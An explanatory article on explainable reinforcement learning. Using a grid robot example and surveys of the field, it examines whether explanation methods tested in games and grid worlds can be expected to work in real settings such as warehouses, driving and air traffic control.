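# Do explanation methods for learned agents still work outside the simple environments where they were tested?

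## Learned agents, explanation methods and how they are tested

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on methods for explaining the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total, without anyone showing it the right action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play video games and to control robots, traffic lights and power grids.

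An agent usually stores what it learns in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with too many numbers for anyone to read. An explanation method produces an account of why the agent acts as it does, for a person to use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that without some understanding of how an agent works, people find it hard to step in when they should, or to trust the agent to act safely. Most tests of explanation methods take place in games and small simulated worlds, but the people who most need explanations work elsewhere.

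### A robot that must reach its charger

In a simple example, a robot moves up, down, left or right on a small grid, one cell at a time. A run begins in the lower left corner, and the charger is three cells to the right. Two routes lead there, with a partition between them. The short route takes three moves, but the last passes the head of a staircase, where the robot slips and falls one time in ten. The long route goes up and around, takes five moves, and is safe. The robot loses 1 point for every move, earns 10 for reaching the charger, and loses 20 for falling. Reaching the charger or falling ends the run.

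The grid, with its rules and its scores, is the environment. The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, here the position of the robot and everything around it. The points that follow each action are the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Finally, the value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Researchers also assign a value to each action in a state, written *Q*(*s*, *a*): the total to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. (Many designers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example leaves out.) For the two routes from the corner the sums are:

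- short route: 0.9 × 10 − 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 4
- long route: 10 − 5 = 5

So a well-trained robot goes up, even though the charger is straight ahead to the right. A bystander who doesn't know about the slippery patch will mistake this for a fault.

A ceiling camera that shows the whole grid gives the robot the state, while a camera on its front gives it only a partial observation. It might see a partition on one side and bare floor ahead, and several cells may look the same. To act well, the robot then has to combine what it sees now with what it saw earlier. This also matters for explanation, because a person looking at the floor plan can easily assume the robot had information it never received.

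On a grid this small, the policy fits in a table with one row per cell, which people can read without a special method. There are far too many possible camera images to list in a table, so designers replace the readable table with a neural network that approximates the policy or the values.

### What an explanation can look like

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. One common way to make one is to blur a small patch of the input image, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. For the robot in the corner, the map might highlight the charger and the staircase, but the viewer would still have to work out why the staircase should send the robot upwards.

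A counterfactual explanation shows a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For the robot, this could be the same grid with the staircase boarded over and the robot heading right. Some methods train a second network to generate images of such situations that stay as close as possible to the original.

Other methods account for an action by the future rewards that the agent expects from it. In reward decomposition the designer splits the reward into named parts before training, so that the agent learns a separate value for each part. The bystander would then see this comparison of the robot's two options:

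| First move from the corner | Charger | Moves | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (long route) | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right (short route) | 9 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

A related approach lists the rewards that the agent expects at each coming step. For example, a robot might expect to lose 1 point at each of the next four steps and then gain 9. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, give a reason for looking ahead in this way. Training optimises the total reward over a whole run, so explaining only the next action can miss what the agent is working towards.

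All of these explain one action in one situation. A surrogate policy covers all of the agent's behaviour, using a simpler model, often a decision tree, that is trained to imitate the agent and is easier to read. The researcher runs the agent, records what it did in each state, and fits the tree to those records. The robot's tree might contain these rules: in the corner, go up; elsewhere in the lower row, go right; in the upper row, go right until level with the charger, then down. Anyone can follow a branch to see why the tree picks a particular move. Milani and colleagues caution that the tree may go wrong in situations that did not come up in the recorded runs. They also caution that even a tree that imitates well is only an approximation of the original network, which still drives the robot.

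A policy summary is a selection of situations or clips meant to show how an agent behaves overall. The question is which clips to pick. Saulières (2026), in a later survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which selects moments by their importance and adds the states just before and after each one for context. Importance here is the gap between the best and the worst action available:

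*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In the corner, the robot's best move is worth 5 and its worst is worth 4, a gap of 1. If a run starts beside the staircase, the best move is worth 6 and driving down the stairs is worth −21, a gap of 27. The summary would therefore show the robot at the stairs and skip the corner. This suits a viewer who worries about accidents, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the robot spends most of its day. Milani and colleagues criticise such summaries for showing extremes without showing how they fit together.

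An explanation can target a single action, a sequence of actions (such as the moves that lost a game), or a whole policy. Saulières found very few methods that explain sequences.

### True of the agent, or helpful to a person

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what drives the agent's behaviour. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a person can do, such as predicting the agent or finding a fault. The robot example shows how easily an explanation can have one without the other.

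Suppose an engineer prints out every multiplication the network performed before the robot moved up. The printout is entirely faithful, but a night supervisor can't use it to decide whether to stop the robot.

Now suppose that every staircase in the robot's training had yellow tape along its edge, and that the network responds to the tape but to nothing else about the stairs. A text generator attached to the robot displays the message "avoiding the stairs". The supervisor reads it, correctly expects the long route, and keeps that aisle clear. The message is useful here, even though it is wrong about why the robot takes that route. In a building without tape, the robot would take the short route past the stairs, and the same message would badly mislead the supervisor. The supervisor could never discover this error just by watching the robot in the taped building.

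People often mistake a third property, plausibility, for these two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing software, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. A plausible explanation is not necessarily useful either, since people can believe that an explanation helped them when it did not.

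Jacovi and Goldberg reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users notice that some explanations look silly, distrust those answers, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

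*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, treats an explanation as faithful if it helps a reader predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In its proposed test, an observer sees a model's answer with and without the explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. This position is less opposed to the previous one than it seems. The users in the invented case only had to judge whether an answer was right, and random punctuation would not help them predict the answer to an altered question. An explanation is less likely to pass a prediction test by accident, but it still can. The message about the stairs would pass on every taped staircase and fail only when someone removed the tape, so the result depends heavily on which altered situations the researcher includes.

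Researchers can't look up an agent's reasons in plain words and compare them with the explanation. They have to use proxies, and each proxy brings its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models. The usual proxy for a surrogate policy is how often the tree and the network choose the same action. This proxy assumes that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. The robot is a counterexample, because a rule that avoids stairs and a rule that avoids yellow tape agree on every floor where all the stairs have tape.

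They also argue for grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input, instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose information and will differ from the model somewhere. The robot's tree might be accurate in the aisles but poor near the stairs. On this view, it makes little sense to call a method faithful without naming the agent and the situations.

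### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels, based on who takes part and what they have to do. Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) still refer to this scheme.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests a method with real users doing the real task. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well explanations written by people help at the same task. For the robot, supervisors on shift would work with and without explanations while someone counted needless stops and missed faults. Such studies take a lot of time and money, but they directly measure how well the method serves its purpose.

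*Human-grounded evaluation* uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might read an explanation and predict the system's output, for example by clicking on the cell where they expect the robot to go next. They might also work out what would have to change for the output to be different, or pick the better of two explanations. In a study of this kind with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Towers and colleagues found that people using a saliency method identified the agent's goal with about chance accuracy, and that their ratings of their own understanding did not track their accuracy.

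*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a computed measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and involves no people. The researcher might count the branches of the robot's tree or calculate the share of cells on which the tree and the network agree. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) list further measures, including robustness, which is whether the explanation stays stable when someone slightly disturbs the input. They found no measure that the whole field accepts. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model is understandable.

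*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns each explanation into predictions about the agent and checks them in states the agent had not met before. Because the predictions come from the explanation, one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a broad policy. A score of 0.46 under this procedure is useful for comparing methods, but it does not mean that 46 per cent of the statements are true.

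The three levels do not correspond exactly to faithfulness and usefulness. Experiments with people measure usefulness, but only for the task the participants were given. A computed measure may assess faithfulness, as the agreement rate does, or only simplicity, as the number of branches in a tree does, and a simple tree may be neither faithful nor useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the type of test they ran. They leave open which computed measures suit which applications, and which simplified tasks preserve what matters in the real ones.

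Suppose a method's trees agree with the robot's network on every cell, and volunteers who read them predict the next move almost every time. The method has still been tested on only one grid, with one agent and one taped staircase. It is unclear whether it would work in a hospital, where the record shows only part of a patient's condition, on a road, where other drivers react to what the agent does, or in a working warehouse, where a supervisor may have ten seconds to decide.

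## The environments in which explanation methods have been tested

The robot's grid holds a charger, a partition and a staircase, and a researcher can put the robot in any cell and watch what it does next. A researcher can do much less of this in a hospital or on a busy road. Milani and colleagues found tests of explanation methods in domains ranging from toy control problems to games to real healthcare data. Seven properties of an environment largely determine how hard an agent's behaviour is to explain and how well anyone can check the explanation.

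### Properties that matter for explanation

How easily an agent can be explained depends on how many inputs it receives and whether they mean anything to a person. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. An explanation can refer to any of them by name. An agent playing an Atari video game usually receives the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. That gives it 28,224 pixel values, none of which means anything to a person by itself.

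*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a method by Li and colleagues (2025) that gives each input a share of the credit for a decision, to the game Ms. Pac-Man. SILVER relied on well-defined inputs and a choice between two actions, whereas Ms. Pac-Man has pixels and nine actions. *ReShap* uses a neural network to condense the screens into 16 features, then fits a decision tree or a regression to those features. The result is compact, but the features have no names, so a reader still has to work out what each one stands for.

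The longer an episode (one run from start to finish), the more there is to explain. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a researcher who explains each action separately would have hundreds of explanations to read and might still miss the larger plan. Explaining sub-goals, such as "cross the nearest bridge", would help, but they know of no objective way to identify an agent's true sub-goal.

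Randomness makes it harder to tell what happened for a reason from what happened by chance. One safe trip past the stairs is weak evidence of how risky the robot's short route is. The agent's own choices can also be partly random. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music recommender that answers 10 per cent of queries with the same pop song. Each choice looks fine by itself, and the fault is visible only across many episodes.

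When some information is hidden from an agent, it may turn left because of something it saw a minute ago, and no marking on the current image can show that. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, lists as one of the field's open problems how to explain agents that have an internal state and do more than react to their current input.

The causes of an agent's action are more complicated when other agents are present. Gyevnar and Towers built a small grid world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. In one example, a farmer is moved three tiles closer to the soldier. This makes the farmer easier to protect, but it also makes a skeleton change course, which gives the soldier time to attack a different skeleton. A full explanation of the soldier's new move has to include the first skeleton's reaction.

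The variety of scenes affects what an agent has to learn. If some of the staircases in its training had been untaped, the robot could not have relied on the tape.

The last property is whether the experimenter can set the state. To check the claim that the robot is avoiding the stairs, a researcher removes the stairs and runs the robot again. A researcher working from old hospital records can't go back to a patient's admission and order a different drug, but can still feed an invented observation to the agent's network and read off its choice. Rachum and colleagues propose measuring behaviour this way on a fixed set of observations. This shows what the agent would do, but not what would happen next, which requires a working environment.

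### How the environments compare

The table sets out nine families of environment. The entries are typical values, and individual environments differ.

| Family | Inputs | Decisions per episode | Chance and hidden information | Other agents | Variety of scenes | Can the experimenter set the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | A few named facts | Tens | Little of either | Usually none | One or a few maps | Yes |
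| Classic control (cart-pole, Lunar Lander) | Two to eight physical quantities | Hundreds | Random start, nothing hidden | None | One scene | Yes |
| Atari games | Thousands of pixels | Thousands | Little chance unless researchers add it; one screen doesn't show speed | Scripted opponents | A few fixed levels | Yes, by saving and reloading the game |
| Procedurally generated games (CoinRun) | Thousands of pixels | Hundreds | Random levels, parts out of view | Scripted opponents | Practically unlimited levels | Yes, by choosing the level |
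| Strategy games (StarCraft II) | Maps and lists of units | Thousands | Opponent's units hidden | An opponent and many units | Several maps | Partly, by building scenarios |
| Driving and robot simulators | Camera images or physical measurements | Hundreds to thousands | Sensor noise, blocked views | Traffic; often none for robots | From one track to whole towns | Mostly |
| Simulators of real operations (traffic signals, heating, aircraft separation, bike sharing) | Tens or more of named measurements | Often no natural end | Uncertain demand or weather | Often many people or vehicles | Depends on the demand data | Yes, within the model |
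| Recorded real data | Named measurements with gaps | Length of the record | Both, to an unknown degree | The people who acted at the time | Whatever occurred | No |
| Live systems | Real sensors | Often open-ended | Both | People and machines | Unlimited | Rarely, and at a cost |

The families cannot be ranked from easy to hard, because one may be easier to explain in one respect and harder in another. A doctor can read each input in a patient record, such as blood pressure, whereas no one can make sense of an Atari screen pixel by pixel. But a researcher can replay an Atari game from any saved moment, which is impossible with a patient's treatment. Chess has a few dozen named pieces, no chance and no hidden information, but the reason for a move may lie many moves ahead.

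### What the surveys counted

The best-known count comes from Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*. They began with 520 search results and ended with 25 papers, all published between 2017 and 2019. A paper could count under more than one domain:

| Domain | Papers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Video games | 16 |
| Grid worlds | 5 |
| Robotics | 4 |
| Networking | 2 |
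| Autonomous vehicles | 2 |
| Defence | 1 |

Wells and Bednarz expected more work on autonomous vehicles, because the papers mention them so often. Only 6 of the 25 papers tried a method on more than one example, and those examples always came from the same domain, such as several games. Pac-Man was the only game that appeared in more than one paper.

Twenty-five papers is a small sample, and the field has grown since. Bekkemoen's review lists the environments used in all 189 studies it covers, most of them published between 2017 and mid-2022. It gives no totals, but Atari games appear in roughly a quarter of the entries and cart-pole in about one in eight. Traffic lights, heating, power grids, ship docking, blood glucose control and patient records also appear, along with a few physical robots. Bekkemoen left out research on multiple learning agents, so we can't tell from the list how common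 multi-agent environments are.

The list also includes studies that used several domains, which Wells and Bednarz had not found. Mishra and colleagues (2022) used taxi navigation, a robot stacking boxes and the choice of HIV drugs. Davoodi and Komeili (2021) used a walking robot, a grid world, Lunar Lander and intensive care records. So wider testing is feasible for at least some methods. Still, Bekkemoen found that many studies use toy environments or games even when the method might be suited to or intended for something else, and asks researchers to state the intended use.

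Most researchers do not compare their explanation method with others, though testing in the same environment would allow direct comparison. Saulières (2026) reviewed papers published up to 2024 and found that 55 of the 238 papers within the field (23 per cent) compared their method with another on explainability. If one method works in Pac-Man and another on a simulated motorway, a developer with a warehouse robot has no basis for choosing between them.

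Part of the difficulty is a shortage of suitable ways to evaluate explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent evaluation frameworks mainly suit systems that make isolated predictions from fixed data, and do not transfer directly to a policy whose actions change what it sees next. Some researchers have built shared tests for agents. *XRL-Bench* (2024) combines environments, explanation methods and measures, and Pocius and colleagues (2019) designed three evaluation tasks in StarCraft II. Milani and colleagues want benchmarks that have standard environments and measures and include people in the evaluation.

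### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

The newest large survey, by Saulières, sorts papers by what they explain and how, so it doesn't provide a new count of environments. Individual papers give some idea of current practice. The eight below came up in a search for new work on explaining learned agents, and all have an identifiable environment or application. They are not a representative sample, so their proportions don't show how common each kind of environment is in the field.

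Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, compare ways of getting language models to explain an agent's actions in words. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) offers the Atari console as a complex system whose inner workings are fully known, so explanations can be checked against them. *D'BEAST* (2026) uses logged bad experiences to explain driving agents. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, study an application whose users are trained professionals.

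| Paper | Environment or application | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Towers | A purpose-built grid world | Illustrating ways to test explanations on people |
| Towers and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man | Comparing explanation methods with users |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Cart-pole and Lunar Lander | Comparing explanations written by language models |
| Qian and colleagues | Two Atari games, a small physics task, and cart-pole as a baseline | Turning an agent into a readable policy |
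| *A Differentiable Atari VCS* | Atari console | Providing a known truth to check explanations against |
| Rachum and colleagues | Motorway driving simulator | Defining behaviours to explain; no method tested |
| *D'BEAST* | Driving | Explaining through past bad experiences |
| Mehmeti and colleagues | Air traffic control | Assisting controllers |

Researchers still regularly test explanation methods on games, grids and small control tasks. Belouadah and colleagues write that earlier studies of explanations by language models typically used one model in one environment. They chose two environments to see how explanation quality changes with the difficulty of the environment, but both are small physics problems with named inputs.

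### Why researchers use simple environments

Many experiments need a lot of agents, which are easier to train on small problems. Gyevnar and Towers describe a test in which people try to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The researcher writes several reward functions, trains a separate agent on each, and asks participants to pick the right goal from a list. Training agents for five goals might take an afternoon on a grid, but it could be very expensive for driving.

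Simple environments take little compute to train in, which is a good reason to use them when an experiment needs many agents or repeated runs. It is a weaker reason when the researcher trains only one agent, because agents trained with little compute can also play badly. Qian and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with three standard algorithms, and one of the agents chose the same action throughout its recorded games. This left almost nothing to explain, and the credit assigned to the agent's inputs was therefore close to zero.

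A second attraction is that the researcher knows the rules and can change them. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, built a method on this. In their example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The method looks for a change to the rules that would make the taxi behave as the observer expected:

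1. It lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains the agent. The taxi still takes the detour, so the walls are not the reason.
2. It removes the need for fuel and retrains. The taxi now goes straight to the passenger.
3. The explanation is that the taxi needed fuel, which the observer did not know.

The method requires a model of the environment that can be changed, though Finkelstein and colleagues argue that a partial model can be enough. The observer must also be able to understand the changes.

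Known rules sometimes also give researchers a right answer. Milani and colleagues suggest that a decision tree should be able to represent the best possible policy in simple environments such as cart-pole. A method that builds trees ought to find that policy, and researchers can check whether it does.

But even a researcher who knows the environment completely has to run experiments on the agent to learn why it acts as it does. The example of the yellow tape shows that the agent's reasons are not the same as the environment's rules. Knowing those rules lets the researcher work out which experiments to run.

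The ability to reset the simulation to an earlier state is probably the best reason for working in a small simulated world, because it lets a researcher test directly whether a claimed reason drove a decision, instead of inferring it from a log. The idea is older than most of the field. Wells and Bednarz describe a system that Johnson built in 1994 to explain the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. It went back to the moment of a decision, changed the situation repeatedly, and recorded how the pilot's action changed.

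Researchers who can set an environment to any state may create unrealistic ones. Qian and colleagues warn that blanking out inputs can produce situations unlike any the agent normally meets, and that the credit assigned to each input then becomes unreliable. For example, a robot's reaction to a staircase floating in mid-air is weak evidence of why it acts as it does on an ordinary floor.

Familiar games make it easier to recruit participants. Most volunteers understand Pac-Man within a minute, while a study of air traffic control needs either controllers or a long briefing. But people who know a game already have ideas about how to play it, and may assume the agent plays the same way. That assumption is sometimes right. Wells and Bednarz cite work by Stamper and Moore in which agents playing Space Invaders made choices similar to those of expert human players, such as shooting the right-most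 enemies first to slow the advance. In other games, the agents' strategies differed more from human play.

A participant may therefore predict the agent correctly because of the explanation or because they grew up playing the game. Gyevnar and Towers note that people may guess an agent's next action. Their proposed goal test allows for agents with strange goals that participants would not guess from knowing the game, such as a soldier that tries to die as soon as possible. A comparison group that sees no explanation also helps separate the effect of the explanation from prior knowledge. The participants are still volunteers rather than professionals, so using a familiar game mainly saves time and money and gives little reason to expect the same result from a controller at work.

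### Simulated does not mean simple

Simulated environments can be complex, although critics of narrow testing sometimes treat "simulated" and "simple" as the same complaint. StarCraft II is entirely simulated, and it has hidden opponents, many units and thousands of decisions. CARLA, a simulator of city driving, has traffic, junctions and camera images. It tests an explanation method on more of the difficulties of real driving than a physical robot on an empty floor would. Among the studies in Bekkemoen's list, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CARLA to explain an agent driving through intersections and roundabouts.

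Real tasks can be very simple. Tabrez and colleagues (2019) tested explanations with a real factory robot, but the task was a version of Sudoku played with colours, which has fixed rules and no hidden information. Keeping a car at a safe distance from the one in front is also a real task, and an agent can do this with a few measurements and control of only the speed. A test on real hardware shows that a method can work with motors and sensors, but not that it can handle many inputs or hidden information.

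Even a complex simulator contains only what its designers put in. It can provide the position and speed of every car at a junction, while a real junction may have only a few detectors buried in the road. An agent trained in the simulator might learn to respond to the length of each queue, and an explanation that refers to these lengths could be faithful and easy to understand. At a real junction where the queues can't be measured, the agent would have to use other inputs, and the explanation would no longer describe what it does.

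## What one test environment can and cannot show

The claim "this explanation method works" is incomplete unless it specifies which agent the method explained, in which environment, for whom, for what task and by what measure. For the robot, a complete claim might be that a decision tree fitted to its network helps volunteers predict its next move on the grid with the taped staircase, as measured by the share of predictions they get right. Changing any of these details makes a new claim, which the old result may or may not support.

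| Entry | In the test | A possible change | Why the result might not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One trained network | The same training from a different random start | The new network may rely on other cues |
| Environment | The taped grid | A warehouse with forklifts and no tape | The tree may need hundreds of branches to match the robot |
| User | Volunteers with time to read | A supervisor on a night shift | The supervisor may have ten seconds |
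| Task | Predicting the next move | Finding out why the robot stopped | The tree's rules may not reveal a faulty sensor |
| Measure | Share of correct predictions | Number of needless stops | People can predict well and still intervene badly |

A network trained on a grid can't drive a forklift, so a researcher who tests an explanation method in a new environment usually has to train a new agent as well. If the method then fails, it is hard to tell whether the new environment or the new agent was responsible.

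Even agents trained the same way can differ internally. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied small language models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts. He looked for a simple component that directs attention to the preceding token. It appeared at much the same point in training across the models, but its position in the network varied more. A claim about when this component forms would therefore be more likely to hold for another model in the family than a claim about where it is.

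Researchers in other fields call the general problem external validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define it as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and measures. They describe most experiments as highly local, often with one setting, one version of the treatment and whichever participants were convenient. They also apply the term to cases no broader than the one tested, such as whether a preschool programme that raised reading scores in Memphis would raise mathematics scores in Dallas.

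In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that gives a language model a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measures how well the agent performs after the model tries to repair it. They have not yet published results, but they list several limits that a single score could hide. A method that helps a language model may not help a person. The faults are invented and may not resemble those that engineers meet. The language model also receives the method as a bundle of papers, code and examples, so a better-written bundle could raise the score even if the method stayed the same.

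An explanation method generalises to a target setting if it meets the same standard there as in the test, for the same purpose, with no adjustments beyond those its instructions specify. The explanation itself can change, and should if the new agent acts for different reasons. The standard may be faithfulness or usefulness, and a method can meet one in the new setting without meeting the other. For example, a decision tree might match a warehouse robot's behaviour as closely as an earlier tree matched the grid robot's, yet be too long for a supervisor to read.

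Anyone claiming that a method generalises also has to state how much of its effect should carry over. *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'* (Cartwright, 2011) distinguishes between expecting an effect of the same size and one in the same direction. A method that improves predictions by 15 points in a game and by 3 points in a warehouse has generalised in direction only. The 3-point gain may be too small to justify the time supervisors spend reading the explanations.

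### When the agent fails but the explanation does not

Agents can also fail to generalise, which is easy to confuse with a failure of the explanation method. The invented cases below all take place in a building the robot has never seen.

| | The explanation is true of the agent | The explanation is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent succeeds** | A robot trained on many kinds of stairs avoids a new staircase. Its tree contains a rule about stairs, and boarding them over makes the robot go straight on. | The same robot avoids the same staircase. A saliency map marks a poster on the wall, but covering the poster changes nothing. |
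| **The agent fails** | A robot that learned to avoid only yellow tape drives down untaped stairs. Its tree correctly shows that it checks for tape and ignores the stairs. | The robot drives down the untaped stairs while its display reads "avoiding the stairs". |

When the tree correctly shows that the robot checks only for tape, the explanation method has generalised even though the robot has not. An engineer needs this explanation because it identifies what to fix. The faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to use include a data-centre cooling agent trained on summer weather and then run in winter, with no error in its code. A method would succeed in this case if it revealed that the agent depends on summer conditions.

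Rachum and colleagues also describe an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. Showing non-experts altered game states as explanations raised the share who identified this flaw from 57 to 90 per cent.

The case of the poster shows the opposite danger. The robot performs well in the new building, so someone who checks only its score will conclude that the explanation still works too. Because a high reward in a new environment is evidence only about the agent, a researcher also has to test the explanation there.

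### The argument from one setting to another

To get from "it worked in this game" to "it will work in that warehouse", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The result is correct for the test environment.
2. The measure captures what matters.
3. Whatever made the method succeed is also present in the target setting.
4. Nothing in the target setting defeats it.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature consists mainly of "threats", or things that might go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Other people can check an assumption only if it is explicit, but Pearl and Bareinboim write that listing threats is safer because it makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

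#### Is the original result correct?

The method may not have worked even in the game. Reinforcement learning results can vary a great deal between training runs, and a study with few participants may find a difference by chance. Researchers can check by training several agents, recruiting more people and adding a comparison group that sees no explanation. Experiments can support the premise that the method worked in the game better than they can support any of the other premises.

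Cartwright grants this premise completely by imagining an ideal trial, in which the two groups differ only in the treatment and its effects. If the treated group does better, the treatment helped at least some of the people in the study. She contrasts this "it-works-somewhere" claim with the one decision-makers need, "it will work for us". A larger or cleaner trial provides better evidence that the treatment works somewhere, but the other three premises still need support.

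#### Does the measure capture what matters?

Shadish and colleagues use the term construct validity for whether the particular people, treatments and measures in a study represent the general things the researcher names. For example, a researcher may count correct predictions and describe this as measuring "understanding".

The planned repair benchmark avoids some of this difficulty by scoring the repaired agent itself:

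score = (*P*(repaired) − *P*(broken)) / (*P*(healthy) − *P*(broken))

The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores. Suppose the healthy robot averages 5 points, the broken one 1, and the repaired one 4. The score is then (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. If the same language model scores 0.5 without any explanation method, the method contributes 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

A repair score may miss most of what explanations are for, but a measure only has to fit the purpose named in the claim. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method could be excellent at helping people decide how far to trust an agent and contribute nothing to repairs, and that a method might raise the score by letting its user bypass understanding. Gyevnar and Towers similarly argue that an explanation designed for debugging helps a researcher but does not help end users judge how far to trust the agent. A company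 that wants its robots repaired can rely on the repair score, but it would be wrong to cite the same score as evidence that passengers will trust a driverless car to the right degree.

A measure that predicts an outcome at first can also stop predicting it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss medical researchers who find that cholesterol predicts heart disease and so use it as a stand-in for the disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, which changes cholesterol levels in the population, and researchers have to work out the effect of the original treatment again. Similarly, if short decision trees helped people in one game, developers might make shortness the goal and produce trees that are easy to read but leave out the reasons people needed.

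#### Is the cause of the success present in the target?

The easiest policy is to assume that a result carries over to a new setting unless someone knows of a relevant difference. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The policy is flawed because someone who knows less about the two settings can name fewer differences, which makes the inference appear better justified.

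Checking that the cause is present leads to a different problem, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. If they must first show that the method works the same way in the target, they need the knowledge they were trying to do without, and having it would make the original study unnecessary.

Steel proposes comparing the two settings only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but not in mice. Nobody could ethically feed it to people in a trial, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without having traced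 the whole process in a living person.

A researcher could treat the robot's tree the same way. For the tree to help a supervisor, the robot's inputs must have names, a tree of readable size must imitate the network, and the supervisor must be able to follow it. Recorded runs from the warehouse are enough to fit a tree and count its branches. If an accurate tree needs 2,000 branches, a study with supervisors is pointless. If it needs 20, the first two conditions hold, and the researcher only has to test whether supervisors can follow the tree.

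This approach depends on knowing roughly why the method succeeded, and sometimes even its inventors don't know. Shadish and colleagues describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other respected researchers could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped from that laboratory. They succeeded after visiting it to learn how to make, store and handle the drug, and where and how deep to inject it. An explanation method may similarly depend on settings that its developers chose by habit and never wrote down.

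When researchers do know which causes the two settings share, they can sometimes calculate what to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim call this problem transportability. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. They take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by the share of that age group in New York:

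*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that the experimenters set the treatment themselves, *z* is the age group, and the star marks New York.

Suppose an explanation method improves predictions by 20 points among people who know the game and by 5 points among newcomers. If two-thirds of the volunteers knew the game, the average gain was 15 points. If only one in ten warehouse supervisors has comparable experience with robots, the expected gain for supervisors is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points.

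The calculation is correct only if people with the same experience gain equally in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily such an assumption fails by replacing age with language skill, which rises with age but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers have different language scores because they learn language earlier and are no older, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, but if their scores differ because they are older, it does. Without a record of people's ages, the data look the same in both cases. The choice of formula therefore depends on why the settings differ, which cannot be determined from statistics alone.

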